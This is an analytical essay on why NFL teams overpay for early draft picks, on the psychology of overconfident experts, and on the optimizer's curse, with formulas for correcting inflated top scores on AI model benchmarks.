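Two players would be expected to start more games than one, so the replacements' combined starts are higher partly because there are two of them. A team can field only 11 players at a time, and a coach who needs one excellent linebacker may have little use for two ordinary ones. Massey and Thaler therefore also compared the original player with only the better of the two replacements. That replacement did better on starts or Pro Bowls, without doing worse on the other, in 48% of trades, and the original player did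 so in 40%. When both replacements counted, the figures were 61% and 24%.

The advantage of trading down therefore shrinks considerably when only the best player matters. The better replacement still cost almost 50% less than the original player, and the team would also have had the other replacement. But the 8,526 trades reuse the same few hundred first-round players from 14 drafts, so they provide much less evidence than 8,526 independent trades would, and an eight-point margin is not large.

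All-star selections show a similar pattern over a longer period. In the curves that Abell and colleagues fitted to about forty years of drafts, the 1st pick had a 60% chance of ever becoming an all-star and the 32nd had a 26% chance. If the 32nd pick trades for 20% of the value of the 1st, a team could exchange the 1st pick for about five picks as good as the 32nd and expect 1.3 all-stars from them, compared with 0.6 from the 1st pick.

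### Players whom teams traded up to get

Averages over all picks could hide good trades. A team that trades up may know something about a player that other teams don't, in which case he should do better than others drafted at the same place. Massey and Thaler compared 221 players for whom teams had traded up with 3,409 others, adjusting for draft position. The traded-up players did slightly better on all four measures (still being in the league, games played, games started and Pro Bowl selection), but none of the differences was statistically significant. They were, for example, 2.7% more likely to be in the league. The teams had given up extra to get a particular player, who then did about as well as his pick number predicted.

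Hadley, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining the draft pick valuation in the National Football League*, analyzed each round separately, using all 4,996 picks from 1993 to 2012. They measured careers by games played, seasons as a starter and weighted approximate value, a statistic that divides a team's success among its players and emphasizes each player's best seasons. First-round players whose teams traded up to draft them did significantly worse on all three measures than other players picked at the same point in the draft. Fourth-round players whose teams traded up for them started for slightly more seasons, and there was no reliable difference in the other rounds.

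Hadley and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain the first-round result. The result could also arise because teams trade up for different positions from those they would otherwise draft. The researchers' model does not adjust for position, and a quarterback who fails to win the starting job hardly plays, while an equally good linebacker might appear in every game as a substitute. The fourth-round gain is weak evidence because seven rounds and three measures give 21 estimates, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

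An earlier study by Hersch and Pelkowski (2016), which Hadley and colleagues cite, found that players acquired by trading up contributed more than others in their first three seasons. Both results can be true if coaches give extra playing time to players their team gave up a lot to get, since the benefit would be largest in the early years and fade later.

Shaffer and Shaffer also ran a small test on 29 trades from the 2021 draft. They gave two high-school football players the PFF grades of the players involved, without saying which team had moved up, and asked who had won each trade. The raters at first disagreed on nine trades. After discussing them, they favored the team that moved down in 19 trades and the team that moved up in four, and called six even. The test covers one draft and depends on how two people weigh one good player against two lesser ones, so it adds little to the larger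 comparisons.

### After the rookie wage scale of 2011

Massey and Thaler's surplus figures come from a period when the top picks were very expensive. Sam Bradford, the 1st pick in 2010, averaged $13 million a year, about 10% of the 2009 salary cap of $128 million (there was no cap in 2010). Fernando Mendoza, the 1st pick in 2026, averages $14.3 million, or 4.8% of that year's cap.

Pay fell less for picks later in the first round. Bleacher Report put the combined yearly cost of the 21st and 25th picks at $5.07 million in 2010 and $3.97 million in 2012. Keefer's *The 2011 NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement and Drafted Player Compensation* attributes the overall fall in first-round pay to a rule limiting yearly raises to 25% of first-year salary. The pay scale by itself had increased pay in the first two rounds. According to Harvard Sports Analysis Collective's *NFL Draft Efficiency Before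 and After the Rookie Wage Scale* (2012), early picks returned much more performance per dollar under the new rules, and late picks returned less.

Cheaper top picks have weakened the loser's curse but not removed it. On the website Open Source Football, the analyst Ben Baldwin recalculated surplus value for players drafted since 2011, excluding quarterbacks. He valued each player by the average yearly pay in his second contract, as a share of the salary cap, and counted players who never got one as zero. The 1st pick costs 4.1% of the cap per year and returns 6.5%, a surplus of about 2.4%. Surplus peaks at 3.7% around the 12th pick, whereas in Massey and Thaler's data it peaked near the start of the second round. Every pick from the 2nd to the 55th still has a higher surplus than the 1st.

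The Chart is also too steep for these players if pay is ignored. It values the 33rd pick at 19.3% of the 1st, while Baldwin's estimate of performance alone puts it at 65%, and PFF's *Revisiting the loser's curse* puts it at 56% for non-quarterbacks, measured by wins above replacement. Hadley and colleagues also get 56%, for the last pick of the first round, but they count games played. Unlike PFF's measure, theirs gives a substitute who appears briefly the same credit as a star, so it makes late picks look more valuable than they are.

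### Brill and Wyner's objection

Brill and Wyner accept the surplus calculation and reproduce the curve with data from the 2013 to 2023 drafts, but they dispute that teams should maximize average surplus. They argue that a team that needs one extraordinary player to win the Super Bowl should rank picks by the probability of landing an elite player. An average does not show how often a pick produces such a player, so they model the whole distribution of outcomes at each pick.

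The chance of getting a star falls faster down the draft than average performance does. Suppose two players' career outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one player's expected level is half a standard deviation higher. He is 1.9 times as likely as the weaker player to finish at least one standard deviation above the weaker player's expected level (31% against 16%), and 4.6 times as likely to finish at least three above it (0.62% against 0.13%).

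In 2013, the Dolphins gave the Raiders the 12th and 42nd picks for the 3rd. Whether that was a good trade depends heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | 3rd pick | 12th and 42nd picks together |
|---|---|---|
| The Chart (points) | 2,200 | 1,680 |
| Massey and Thaler's price curve (1st pick = 1) | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Open Source Football, surplus of non-quarterbacks (best pick = 100) | 67 | 175 |
| Brill and Wyner, chance of an elite player (1st pick = 1) | 0.893 | 0.639 |

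Miami got a bargain at market prices. It made a very bad trade in terms of surplus value, since the 12th pick alone is worth more than the 3rd. But if picks are valued by the chance of getting an elite player, the 3rd was worth 1.4 times as much as the two picks Miami gave up, close to the Chart's ratio of 1.3. By that measure, the market had priced the picks sensibly and Miami did well.

Massey and Thaler found that trading down generally did not reduce a team's Pro Bowl selections, which seems to contradict this, but the two findings rest on different definitions of "elite." About 34 players a season reached the Pro Bowl within five years of being drafted. Brill and Wyner's definition is much stricter. They tried different thresholds of market pay and found that the chance of drafting an elite player matched trade prices best when "elite" meant worth at least 19.7% of the salary cap. In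 their data, eight of the 65 quarterbacks met that standard, and no player at any other position did.

The steep price curve is therefore easiest to defend for a team that is looking for a quarterback. Miami was not looking for one when it used the 3rd pick on Dion Jordan, a defensive end, and by the best-fitting definition no defensive end in the data was elite. Teams that need a quarterback may well set the price of early picks for everyone, but then a team that wants another position overpays at that price, and a team that has an early pick and doesn't need a quarterback should sell it.

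Baldwin's surplus figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a quarterback must be to become elite to justify trading up for him. The 12th and 42nd picks carry a combined surplus of about 6.5% of the cap, and the 3rd pick costs about 3.8% in pay. A team that trades the first two picks for the third would need a player worth about 10.3% of the cap per year to cover both amounts, but the average non-quarterback taken 3rd is worth about 6.3%. If a quarterback is worth 19.7% when he becomes elite and nothing otherwise, he needs a 52% chance of becoming elite. If he is worth 5% otherwise, he needs a 36% chance. Across Brill and Wyner's data, 12% of quarterbacks succeeded by this standard. The rate must be higher among those taken at the very top, but a team would need to believe that it was several times higher, or that an elite quarterback is worth far more than he is paid.

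Teams may have good reason to believe the latter. The salary cap limits what any team can offer a quarterback, and a title may be worth more to an owner than a steady winning record. But Brill and Wyner chose the 19.7% threshold because it fits the prices. Raising the threshold generally makes the curve steeper, so some threshold would probably have come close to almost any steep price curve. The good fit shows that a sensible goal could produce these prices, but not that teams have that goal or correctly estimate the chance of finding an elite player.

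The available evidence leans against the idea that trading up for early picks helps teams win. Massey and Thaler added up the surplus each team had gained or lost in draft trades over four years and compared it with the team's record from 1997 to 2008. An improvement of one standard deviation in trading went with about 0.3 more wins in a 16-game season. The result was barely statistically significant, and it narrowly missed significance after they adjusted for the number of picks. Using only the last four seasons, they estimated 1.5 more wins per season. Estimates that differ this much are not precise, and well-run teams may both trade well and win for other reasons.

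Vanderbilt Business describes a study by Lapré and Palazzolo of the drafts and seasons from 1998 to 2021. The value of the picks a team held after trading affected whether it reached the playoffs a few years later, but the value of the picks it was originally given had no effect. The New England Patriots, the strongest team of the period, were given the least valuable picks but held more value after trades than 21 other teams, measured on a flatter curve than the Chart's.

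These results are about playoff places and games won, while Brill and Wyner's argument is about Super Bowls, which are too rare for a similar test over a decade or two. Neither study separates teams that moved up for a quarterback from teams that moved up for another player. Brill and Wyner list a test on new data, with Massey and Thaler, as forthcoming.

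## Why experienced rankers stay overconfident

NFL executives are specialists with a lot at stake, and they can see how every player they passed over turned out. Massey and Thaler still expected them to overpay for early picks, because experiments on human judgment had found several tendencies that would lead teams to do so. Trading records alone cannot separate these tendencies, since each would make early picks overpriced. The evidence for each comes mostly from outside football.

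### Forecasts that stray too far from the average

A sound forecast combines the evidence about a candidate with the base rate, meaning how often candidates of that kind succeed. The weaker the evidence, the closer the forecast should stay to the base rate. Massey and Thaler cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973), who found that people's intuitive predictions are more extreme than their evidence justifies.

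First-round picks have more early seasons without a start than early seasons with a Pro Bowl selection. An invented example shows how much this low base rate should temper a good scouting report. Suppose one first-round player in eight becomes a star, and scouts give their top grade to 60% of the future stars and 20% of the others. Among 80 players, 10 are future stars and 70 are not, so 6 stars and 14 others receive the top grade. A player with that grade has a 30% chance of becoming a star. The scouts are good at their job, because their top grade more than doubles a player's chances, but a team that treats the player as a near-certain star is badly overconfident.

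The base rate doesn't show that teams make this mistake, but Massey and Thaler write in a footnote that scouts predicted exceptional NFL careers more often than players achieved them, and that ratings were unrelated to performance among the predicted superstars. This is the most direct evidence that the rankers are overconfident, and not just that the prices are too high. However, the analysis is unpublished, and the footnote gives no figures. The lack of a relation among predicted superstars is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because their ratings differ little and luck could hide a real relation.

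Massey and Thaler suggest that scouts have a professional reason not to moderate their forecasts. Moderating them means admitting a limited ability to tell good players from great ones, which is what teams hire scouts to do. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would matter most at the top of the draft, where observers repeatedly describe players as "once-in-a-lifetime".

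### More information, more confidence

Teams keep collecting information about prospects until draft day. In several experiments, extra information raised confidence much more than accuracy.

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges a young man's life history in four installments. Eight of the judges were clinical psychologists and the rest were students. After each installment, all the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated their confidence in each answer. Average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%.

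Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar study of eight expert horse-race handicappers. Massey and Thaler credit this study to Slovic and Bernard Corrigan, and Big Al (2020) reprints Slovic's description in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. Each expert saw a list of 88 variables from the horses' past-performance charts and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, once with each amount of information, and stated how confident he was.

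On average, the experts were as accurate with five variables as with 40. As they received more, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. When they ranked the same races again, they often changed their order, and changed it more when they had more information. The flat average accuracy is not very surprising, since each expert had already picked the five variables he considered most useful, but they were wrong to think that the other 35 had helped.

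Eight handicappers are a small sample, but later work found the same pattern. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More Information Makes You More Confident If Not More Accurate* (2011) describes one of them, in which people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They began with six performance measures per team and received six more at a time, up to 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% while confidence rose from 68% to 79%, so the gap between them more than doubled, from 5 points to 12.

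Some information can even make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports a real betting experiment in which fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names improved their predictions.

Massey and Thaler apply these findings to the draft by analogy, without measuring how teams' confidence changes as they learn more about a player. They expect the effect to be strongest at the top of the draft, because the most famous prospects get the most attention and analysis. They also found the largest gap between price and performance there.

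### Misjudging rivals and fearing regret

A team that likes a player has to guess whether he will still be available when its turn comes. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, a bias called false consensus. Massey and Thaler suggest that a team will therefore believe its rivals rate the player as highly as it does, and will trade up when it could have waited.

Massey and Thaler also suggest that teams give up more for high picks to avoid regret, because missing out on a superstar would be especially painful. A rejected star may spend ten years on television playing for someone else, whereas few people remember the ordinary players a team could have had by trading down. For both ideas, they cite general psychology research and offer no data from the draft. A team can also want to avoid regret without being overconfident. An executive may know that the odds are poor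 and still give up a lot to avoid being the one who passed on a legend. In that case, as in Brill and Wyner's argument about elite players, the choice would reflect what the buyer wants rather than a mistaken belief.

Massey and Thaler also point to the winner's curse. The team that most overrates a player is the most likely to draft him, so teams tend to be disappointed in their picks even when the league as a whole judges players without bias.

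### Why experience does not correct the error

Chess is a good test of whether experts learn from years of public results, because every tournament game updates a player's public rating. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their actual rating. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent would be expected to score about 63% in their games. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

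Low-rated chess players overestimated themselves most, and top-rated players judged themselves accurately. The most skilled NFL executives might also judge themselves accurately, but they get much poorer feedback than chess players. An executive makes a handful of important choices a year and has to wait several seasons to judge them, and by then he may have lost his job.

Massey and Thaler argue that learning from experience would take systematic data collection like their own, and that organizations rarely do it. Executives who rely on memory are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one saw the outcome coming. A team that did not write down its full ranking before the draft cannot easily check how highly it rated a player who failed.

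The Chart reflected trades that executives had valued by intuition, so if those executives were overconfident, the Chart preserved their overconfidence. According to Vanderbilt Business, the teams that adopted it were trying to copy the Cowboys' success. The Cowboys won three Super Bowls in the 1990s, but the stars of those teams, Troy Aikman, Michael Irvin and Emmitt Smith, had all joined by 1990, before the Chart existed.

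The Chart also discourages teams from acting on better knowledge. Massey and Thaler point out that a team that sold an early pick below the Chart price would face criticism from fans and the press.

Prices since then show little sign of steady correction. Nathanson (2023), in *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time*, fitted price curves to 856 trades of picks from 1983 to 2023. Teams agree on prices far more than they used to. The typical trade missed the fitted curve by about 14 draft places in the decade to 1992, but by only 6 in the decade to 2023. The value of the 10th pick relative to the 1st has gone up and down, from 71% in the period to 1994 to 60% in 1995–2004, 72% in 2005–2014 and 64% in 2015–2023. Nathanson found no immediate change after Massey and Thaler first circulated their paper in 2005.

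The steeper curve after 2014 may reflect the 2011 pay scale, which made the top picks cheaper and therefore more valuable, rather than a failure to learn. Nathanson's estimates also conflict with those of Massey and Thaler, who put the 10th pick at only 44% of the value of the 1st for 1983–1992. Massey and Thaler used only trades of same-year picks, whereas Nathanson included future picks. Because the trend depends so much on which trades are included, it is weak evidence of whether teams are learning.

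Well-run teams rarely hold the earliest draft picks, so they cannot push prices down by selling them. Massey and Thaler compare these teams to sensible oil companies in an auction of drilling rights, which can do nothing but stay out while their rivals overpay.

Massey and Thaler doubt that competition corrects the error by putting better people in charge. They quote the economist Gary Becker's argument that if only 10% of people can calculate probabilities well, those people will end up in the jobs that require it. In response, they cite a 2006 study by the economist David Romer of coaches' choices on fourth down, a team's last chance to keep the ball, when it can kick the ball away or try to gain the yards it needs. They conclude from the study that NFL coaches are not among Becker's 10%.

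### Testing whether some teams draft better

A team's confidence might be justified if it had a better record than its rivals. Massey tested this by comparing the number of games each player started in his first five years with the long-run average for his draft position. If some teams judged players better, the players a team chose in one draft would tend to beat expectations together. Massey found no such differences between teams. Teams that did well in one draft also did not tend to do well in the next. The correlation between consecutive years was −0.14 for the drafts of 1991 to 2006, which was not statistically significant. That correlation would be significant with about 200 independent pairs of drafts, so the test probably used fewer and could have missed small differences between teams.

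Football Perspective's *Are certain teams better at drafting than others* has more data, covering over 1,000 pairs of consecutive drafts since 1970 and measuring players by approximate value. The correlation between a team's results in one draft and the next was 0.07. With 1,000 independent pairs the standard error is about 0.03, so the correlation is small but distinguishable from zero. If it reflects lasting differences between teams, they account for about 7% of the variation in yearly draft results. The 50 best draft classes beat expectations by an average of 77 points, but the same teams beat them by only 4 points the following year and by 3 the year before.

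Averaging over several years should bring out small differences in skill. With a yearly correlation of r, the correlation between one three-year average and the next is

3r / (1 + 2r)

If general managers' skill is constant and their draft results correlate at 0.07 from one year to the next, results over consecutive three-year spans should correlate at about 0.18. *No Team Can Beat the NFL Draft* (Paine, 2014) found a correlation of 0.24 between such spans for individual managers, but only 0.03 from one year to the next. The three-year comparison includes only managers who kept their jobs for six seasons, so it may not be typical. Managers may have a little lasting skill, but too little for a team to identify from a few good drafts.

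Some of that apparent skill may come from coaching, because a club that coaches young players well will have good draft results without choosing better players. Results also depend on who is already on the team. The Pittsburgh Steelers had one of the best drafts ever in 1974, but none of their 21 picks from 1975 ever started a game for them, partly because the team was already so strong.

In *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, Paine ran the same test on the drafts of 2014 to 2023 and again found no correlation from year to year in teams' results. The Kansas City Chiefs had the best record of that decade but had been mediocre at best in the previous one, while the Seattle Seahawks went from best to ordinary. Paine measures players over five seasons, which the newest ones had not finished, so the results for the most recent years are noisier.

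People still judge some drafters brilliant and others incompetent. In 2007 many people considered Bill Polian of the Indianapolis Colts and A.J. Smith of the San Diego Chargers the best drafters in the league. The Chargers then drafted 40 players from 2007 to 2012, only one of whom had reached the Pro Bowl when Football Perspective counted. Polian and Smith were both eventually fired. If every draft were a coin toss between a good and a bad result, about four of the 32 teams would still have three good drafts in a row. Massey uses the economist Matthew Rabin's term "fictitious variation" for the skill differences that people read into such runs.

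### Equally skilled experts

A more flattering explanation for the lack of lasting differences is that the experts are all very good. Results depend on both skill and luck, so as differences in skill shrink, luck accounts for more of the remaining variation. The writer Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. Football Perspective illustrates it by imagining a draft with one general manager and 31 random fans. The manager would do very well most years, but he can't stand out against 31 other professionals.

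This explanation fits the evidence that teams rank players well when their draft positions are far apart, and it means that a correlation near zero is no reason to dismiss the scouts. But it does not justify giving up so much for early picks. What a team gives up should depend on how much better an early pick is likely to be than a later one. The average results at each draft position already reflect all of the league's skill, so equal skill among teams is no reason to expect more from the 3rd pick than past 3rd picks have delivered.

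Trading up is also harder to defend if teams are equally good judges of players. A team usually trades up because it rates a player more highly than the teams with earlier picks do, and if those teams judge equally well, the disagreement is at least as likely to come from its own error as from theirs. Paine cites an analysis by Jason Lisk in which teams with top-five picks chose the player who went on to have the best career only 10.3% of the time, compared with about 5% for first-round picks outside the top ten. A team can still argue, as Brill and Wyner do, that it needs an elite player, but that argument doesn't depend on judging players better than other teams do.

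Equal skill and overconfidence are therefore compatible. Thirty-two equally good teams can each believe that they are better than the rest.

### Signs of overconfidence in an organization's own records

An organization can check itself only if it wrote down its forecasts before it knew the results. It can then fit a line to the forecasts and the results, measured on the same scale:

result = a + b × forecast

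If b, the slope from regressing results on forecasts, is 1, candidates whose forecasts differed by ten points had results that differed by ten points on average. If b is 0.4, their results differed by only four points, so the forecasts were too extreme. Bad luck that strikes candidates at random makes the estimate of b less precise but does not systematically lower it. The check also works when the organization has results only for the candidates it chose, provided it chose them by these forecasts. With few candidates, the estimate of b will be too imprecise to distinguish 0.4 from 1.

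Forecasts made in words need a simpler check. If managers called 20 hires exceptional and five turned out to be, "exceptional" meant a 25% chance in practice. People who set salaries or made plans as if it meant 80% were overconfident.

An organization should also list the occasions on which it gave up more to get its first choice, by offering more money, dropping other options or committing early. It often lacks results for the runner-up, but it can compare these favorites with candidates it had ranked equally high and got without giving up more. If the favorites did no better, it gained nothing from the extra concessions. To test for false consensus, it can count how many of the candidates it wanted but did not rush to secure were still available when it was ready to choose.

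To find out whether more information helps, the organization can save its ranking at each stage and compare each version with the eventual results. If the ranking after two interviews does as well as the one after six, the last four interviews made the rankers more confident without making them more accurate. The organization can also have its rankers judge the same files again some weeks later, with the names removed, as the handicappers did with their races. A ranker who often picks a different winner the second time has no good reason to pay much for his first choice.

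Finally, an organization can look at how it treats its rankers. If it promotes people after one or two good choices and removes them after one or two bad ones, it is assuming that short records reveal skill. Fifty years of football drafts do not support that assumption.

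## Calculating how far the top score overstates the winner

An organization that compares its forecasts with later results will usually find that its first choices did worse than predicted. This can happen without overconfidence. Candidates reach the top partly through luck, so the highest forecast tends to be too high even if every forecast is right on average. J. Richard Harrison and James March analyzed such "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Simple formulas give its size, so a ranker can allow for it in advance. A ranker who instead pays or plans as if the top score were the true score is overconfident.

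### Why unbiased scores produce an inflated winner

Let μ be a candidate's true score and m its measured score. The measured score is unbiased if m averages to μ over many repetitions of the test with new tasks. Suppose every candidate's score is unbiased. Let B be the candidate with the highest true score and W the candidate with the highest measured score. B is the same in every repetition, but W may change.

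In every repetition, m(W) is at least as high as m(B), because W came first. So m(W) must average at least as much as m(B), which averages μ(B). And μ(B) is at least as high as μ(W), because no candidate is better than B. Therefore:

average of m(W) ≥ μ(B) ≥ average of μ(W)

The two ends are equal only if no other candidate ever outscores B. A score is unbiased for a candidate picked before the test, but the ranker picks the winner after the test, partly because of the errors in the winner's score.

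Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of marketing experiments, split the overstatement into two parts:

m(W) − μ(W) = [m(W) − μ(B)] + [μ(B) − μ(W)]

The last term, μ(B) − μ(W), is the regret, which is what the ranker loses by not choosing the best candidate. A ranker who only wants to choose well needs to consider only the regret, but one who has to predict how the chosen candidate will perform needs the whole sum.

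The regret is easy to leave out of the calculation. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, each measured with a standard error of 1. Their 2007 *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* replaced the figures for the overstatement. The original figures match m(W) − μ(B), which omits the regret.

| Gap between neighboring options (standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best | Overstatement, as first printed | Overstatement, corrected |
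|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when it doesn't matter which one is chosen. It shrinks slowly as the gaps between them grow. When each option is one standard error better than the next, the ranker picks the best one almost three times out of four, but the winning score is still half a standard error too high on average.

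The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that choosing the top score is still a sound decision and only the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. His own work on the problem concerns many small decisions, each between two options. For example, a firm might pick the better-scoring of two models for each of twenty departments and add up the twenty predicted benefits. If it chose at random, good and bad luck in the tests would cancel out. Because it always picks the higher score, the errors lean upward in every department, and the total is too high.

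Papers on AI often call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. In an auction, several bidders estimate the value of the same object, such as a drilling site, and each sees only its own estimate. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and so tends to overpay. The mathematics is similar because the highest of several noisy estimates wins in both cases. But a bidder must lower its bid without knowing its rivals' estimates. In the optimizer's curse, one ranker sees every candidate's score, so it has the data it needs to work out a correction. The ranker also need not lose money. A buyer who takes the higher-scoring of two models sold at the same price has been too optimistic, but has not overpaid.

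### The expected excess among equally good candidates

Take K candidates with the same true score, each measured with standard error σ. If their errors are independent, the top score exceeds the true score on average by σ·κ_K, where κ_K is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal curve. For two draws, the larger equals their average plus half the distance between them. That distance averages 2/√π, or 1.13, so κ_2 is 0.56. For any K, with φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the share of it below x,

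κ_K = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Models on the same benchmark do not have independent errors, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard lowers all their scores together. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, therefore divide each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of the candidate's own. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the candidate's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect who wins, and it averages zero. Only the candidate's own part inflates the top score:

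expected excess = σ · √(1 − ρ) · κ_K

For models with a true score of 78% on 500 tasks, σ is 1.85 percentage points. The top score among ten such models is on average about 2.9 points too high if their errors are independent, and about 1.6 points too high if ρ is 0.7.

| Equally good models | κ_K | Excess in points, ρ = 0 | Excess in points, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
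| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Leaderboards rarely report ρ, but anyone with the results of each task can calculate the expected excess without it. Let q be the share of tasks that exactly one of two models passes. For equally good models, (1 − ρ)σ² equals q/(2n), so the expected excess is κ_K·√(q/(2n)). If the true score is 78% and the correlation is 0.7, any two models get different results on about 10% of the tasks.

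The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, and only those close enough to win by luck count toward K. On a leaderboard with 173 entries, most are too far behind to matter. It also shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which Xu and colleagues turn into a rule for designing benchmarks. If δ is the excess multiplied by √n, a designer who wants to keep the expected excess below ε needs about (δ/ε)² tasks. For ten equal models that disagree on 10% of tasks, keeping it below half a point takes about 4,700 tasks. (Their own estimate for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified, which allows for any pattern of correlation, is 0.9 points.)

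Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a firm tests a new model against its current one and switches only if the new one scores higher. If the new model is really worse by one standard error of the measured difference, it will still score higher 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the measured gain in those cases overstates the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average, although the error averages zero over all such tests.

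### How much of a lead to believe

Real candidates are not all equally good, so part of a measured lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of the true scores in a group of comparable candidates, and e the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, leaving out the luck they all share. The measured scores then have variance s² + e², and the genuine share of it is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

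h² is also the slope that predicts true scores from measured ones. That slope is the covariance of true and measured scores divided by the variance of measured scores, and the covariance is s² because the errors are unrelated to ability. If true scores and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is the group average plus h² times the candidate's measured distance from that average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The estimated lead of one candidate over another is likewise h² times the measured lead.

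Suppose ten models have measured scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a 500-task benchmark, and any two of them disagree on about 10% of the tasks. Then e, the noise in each model's score relative to the others, is about 1.0 point, and s², the variance of the true scores, is about 1.4² − 1.0², or 0.96. That makes h², the share of the measured variance that comes from real differences, about 0.49, so a measured lead of two points implies an expected true lead of about one point.

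An organization that has fitted a line to its past forecasts and results already has an estimate of h². If the forecasts were raw scores, the estimate is the slope b.

Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse if s and the group average are right. Given all the data, each candidate's true score then equals its shrunken estimate on average, whichever candidate the ranker chooses. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in 2006, and Gelman and two colleagues independently published a similar one a year later.

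Shrinkage pulls the scores together without changing their order when every candidate faces the same noise, but it can change the order when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the models in a group average 78% with a true standard deviation of 3 points, and each is tested on a separate set of tasks. One scores 84% on 50 tasks and another scores 81% on 500. The standard errors are about 5.9 and 1.9 points, so h² is 0.21 for the first model and 0.72 for the second. Their shrunken scores are 79.2% and 80.2%, so the second model is more likely to be the better one despite its lower raw score.

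Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models, from the Qwen family, sorted questions and bank customers' messages into categories or solved grade-school math problems. In each round a model proposed up to four new versions of its instructions, and Hu and Tang scored each version on 600 tasks. They divided the tasks at random into a smaller set for choosing the best version and a larger set for checking it. The formula predicted what share of the winner's lead over the average version would remain on the checking set. Across nine settings and choosing sets of 8 to 256 tasks, its predictions missed the observed share by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With 16 tasks in the choosing set, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained on the checking set.

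Assuming a normal curve caused some of those misses. A few rewrites were disastrous, and such extreme cases make the formula overestimate how much of a lead is real. Using the actual distribution of results cut the average miss to 0.034.

Estimating s from a small field is the harder problem in practice. The variance of ten measured scores has a standard error of about 47% of its value. In the example with a two-point lead, h² could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.65, so the lead could shrink to anywhere between almost 0 and 1.3 points. The average also has to come from a sensible group. Shrinking a leading model's score toward the average of every entry a leaderboard has ever had would pull its estimate toward the scores of models that no buyer is considering.

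### Putting two models in the right order

Buyers often have to decide between just two models. If both have attempted the same tasks, the tasks that both passed or both failed say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Score each task +1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the measured gap. If the true gap is Δ and the models disagree on a share q of the tasks, one task's number has variance q − Δ², so over n tasks

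standard error of the gap = √((q − Δ²)/n)

chance of the right order = Φ(Δ · √n / √(q − Δ²))

Take a true gap of 1 point and disagreement on 20% of the tasks. On 500 tasks the standard error is 2.0 points, so the gap is half a standard error and the better model comes out ahead about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the 100 or so tasks on which the models differ, the better one wins an average of 52.5. To order the two correctly 95% of the time, Δ·√n/√(q − Δ²) must reach 1.645, which gives

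n = 1.645² · (q − Δ²) / Δ²

or about 5,400 tasks.

| True gap | Tasks needed if models disagree on 10% | Tasks needed if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| 1 point | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 points | 670 | 1,350 |
| 5 points | 110 | 210 |

Testing the two models on separate sets of tasks would be wasteful. At a true score near 78%, each set would need about 9,300 tasks to rank models one point apart with the same reliability.

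These numbers are for getting the order right, which takes fewer tasks than showing that the gap is statistically significant. To have an 80% chance that a one-point gap passes a two-sided significance test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 15,700 tasks with 20% disagreement. The usual test is McNemar's, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A two-point lead on 500 tasks might come from winning 55 of 100 disagreements. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so that lead is weak evidence.

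The guarantee behind such a test holds only if the two models were chosen beforehand. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds when an evaluator picks the best of several candidates and then tests it on the same tasks. If ten new models are all exactly as good as the current one, and the evaluator tests only the top scorer against it with a one-sided test at the 5% level, that model will pass about 25% of the time.

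### Errors that more tasks cannot remove

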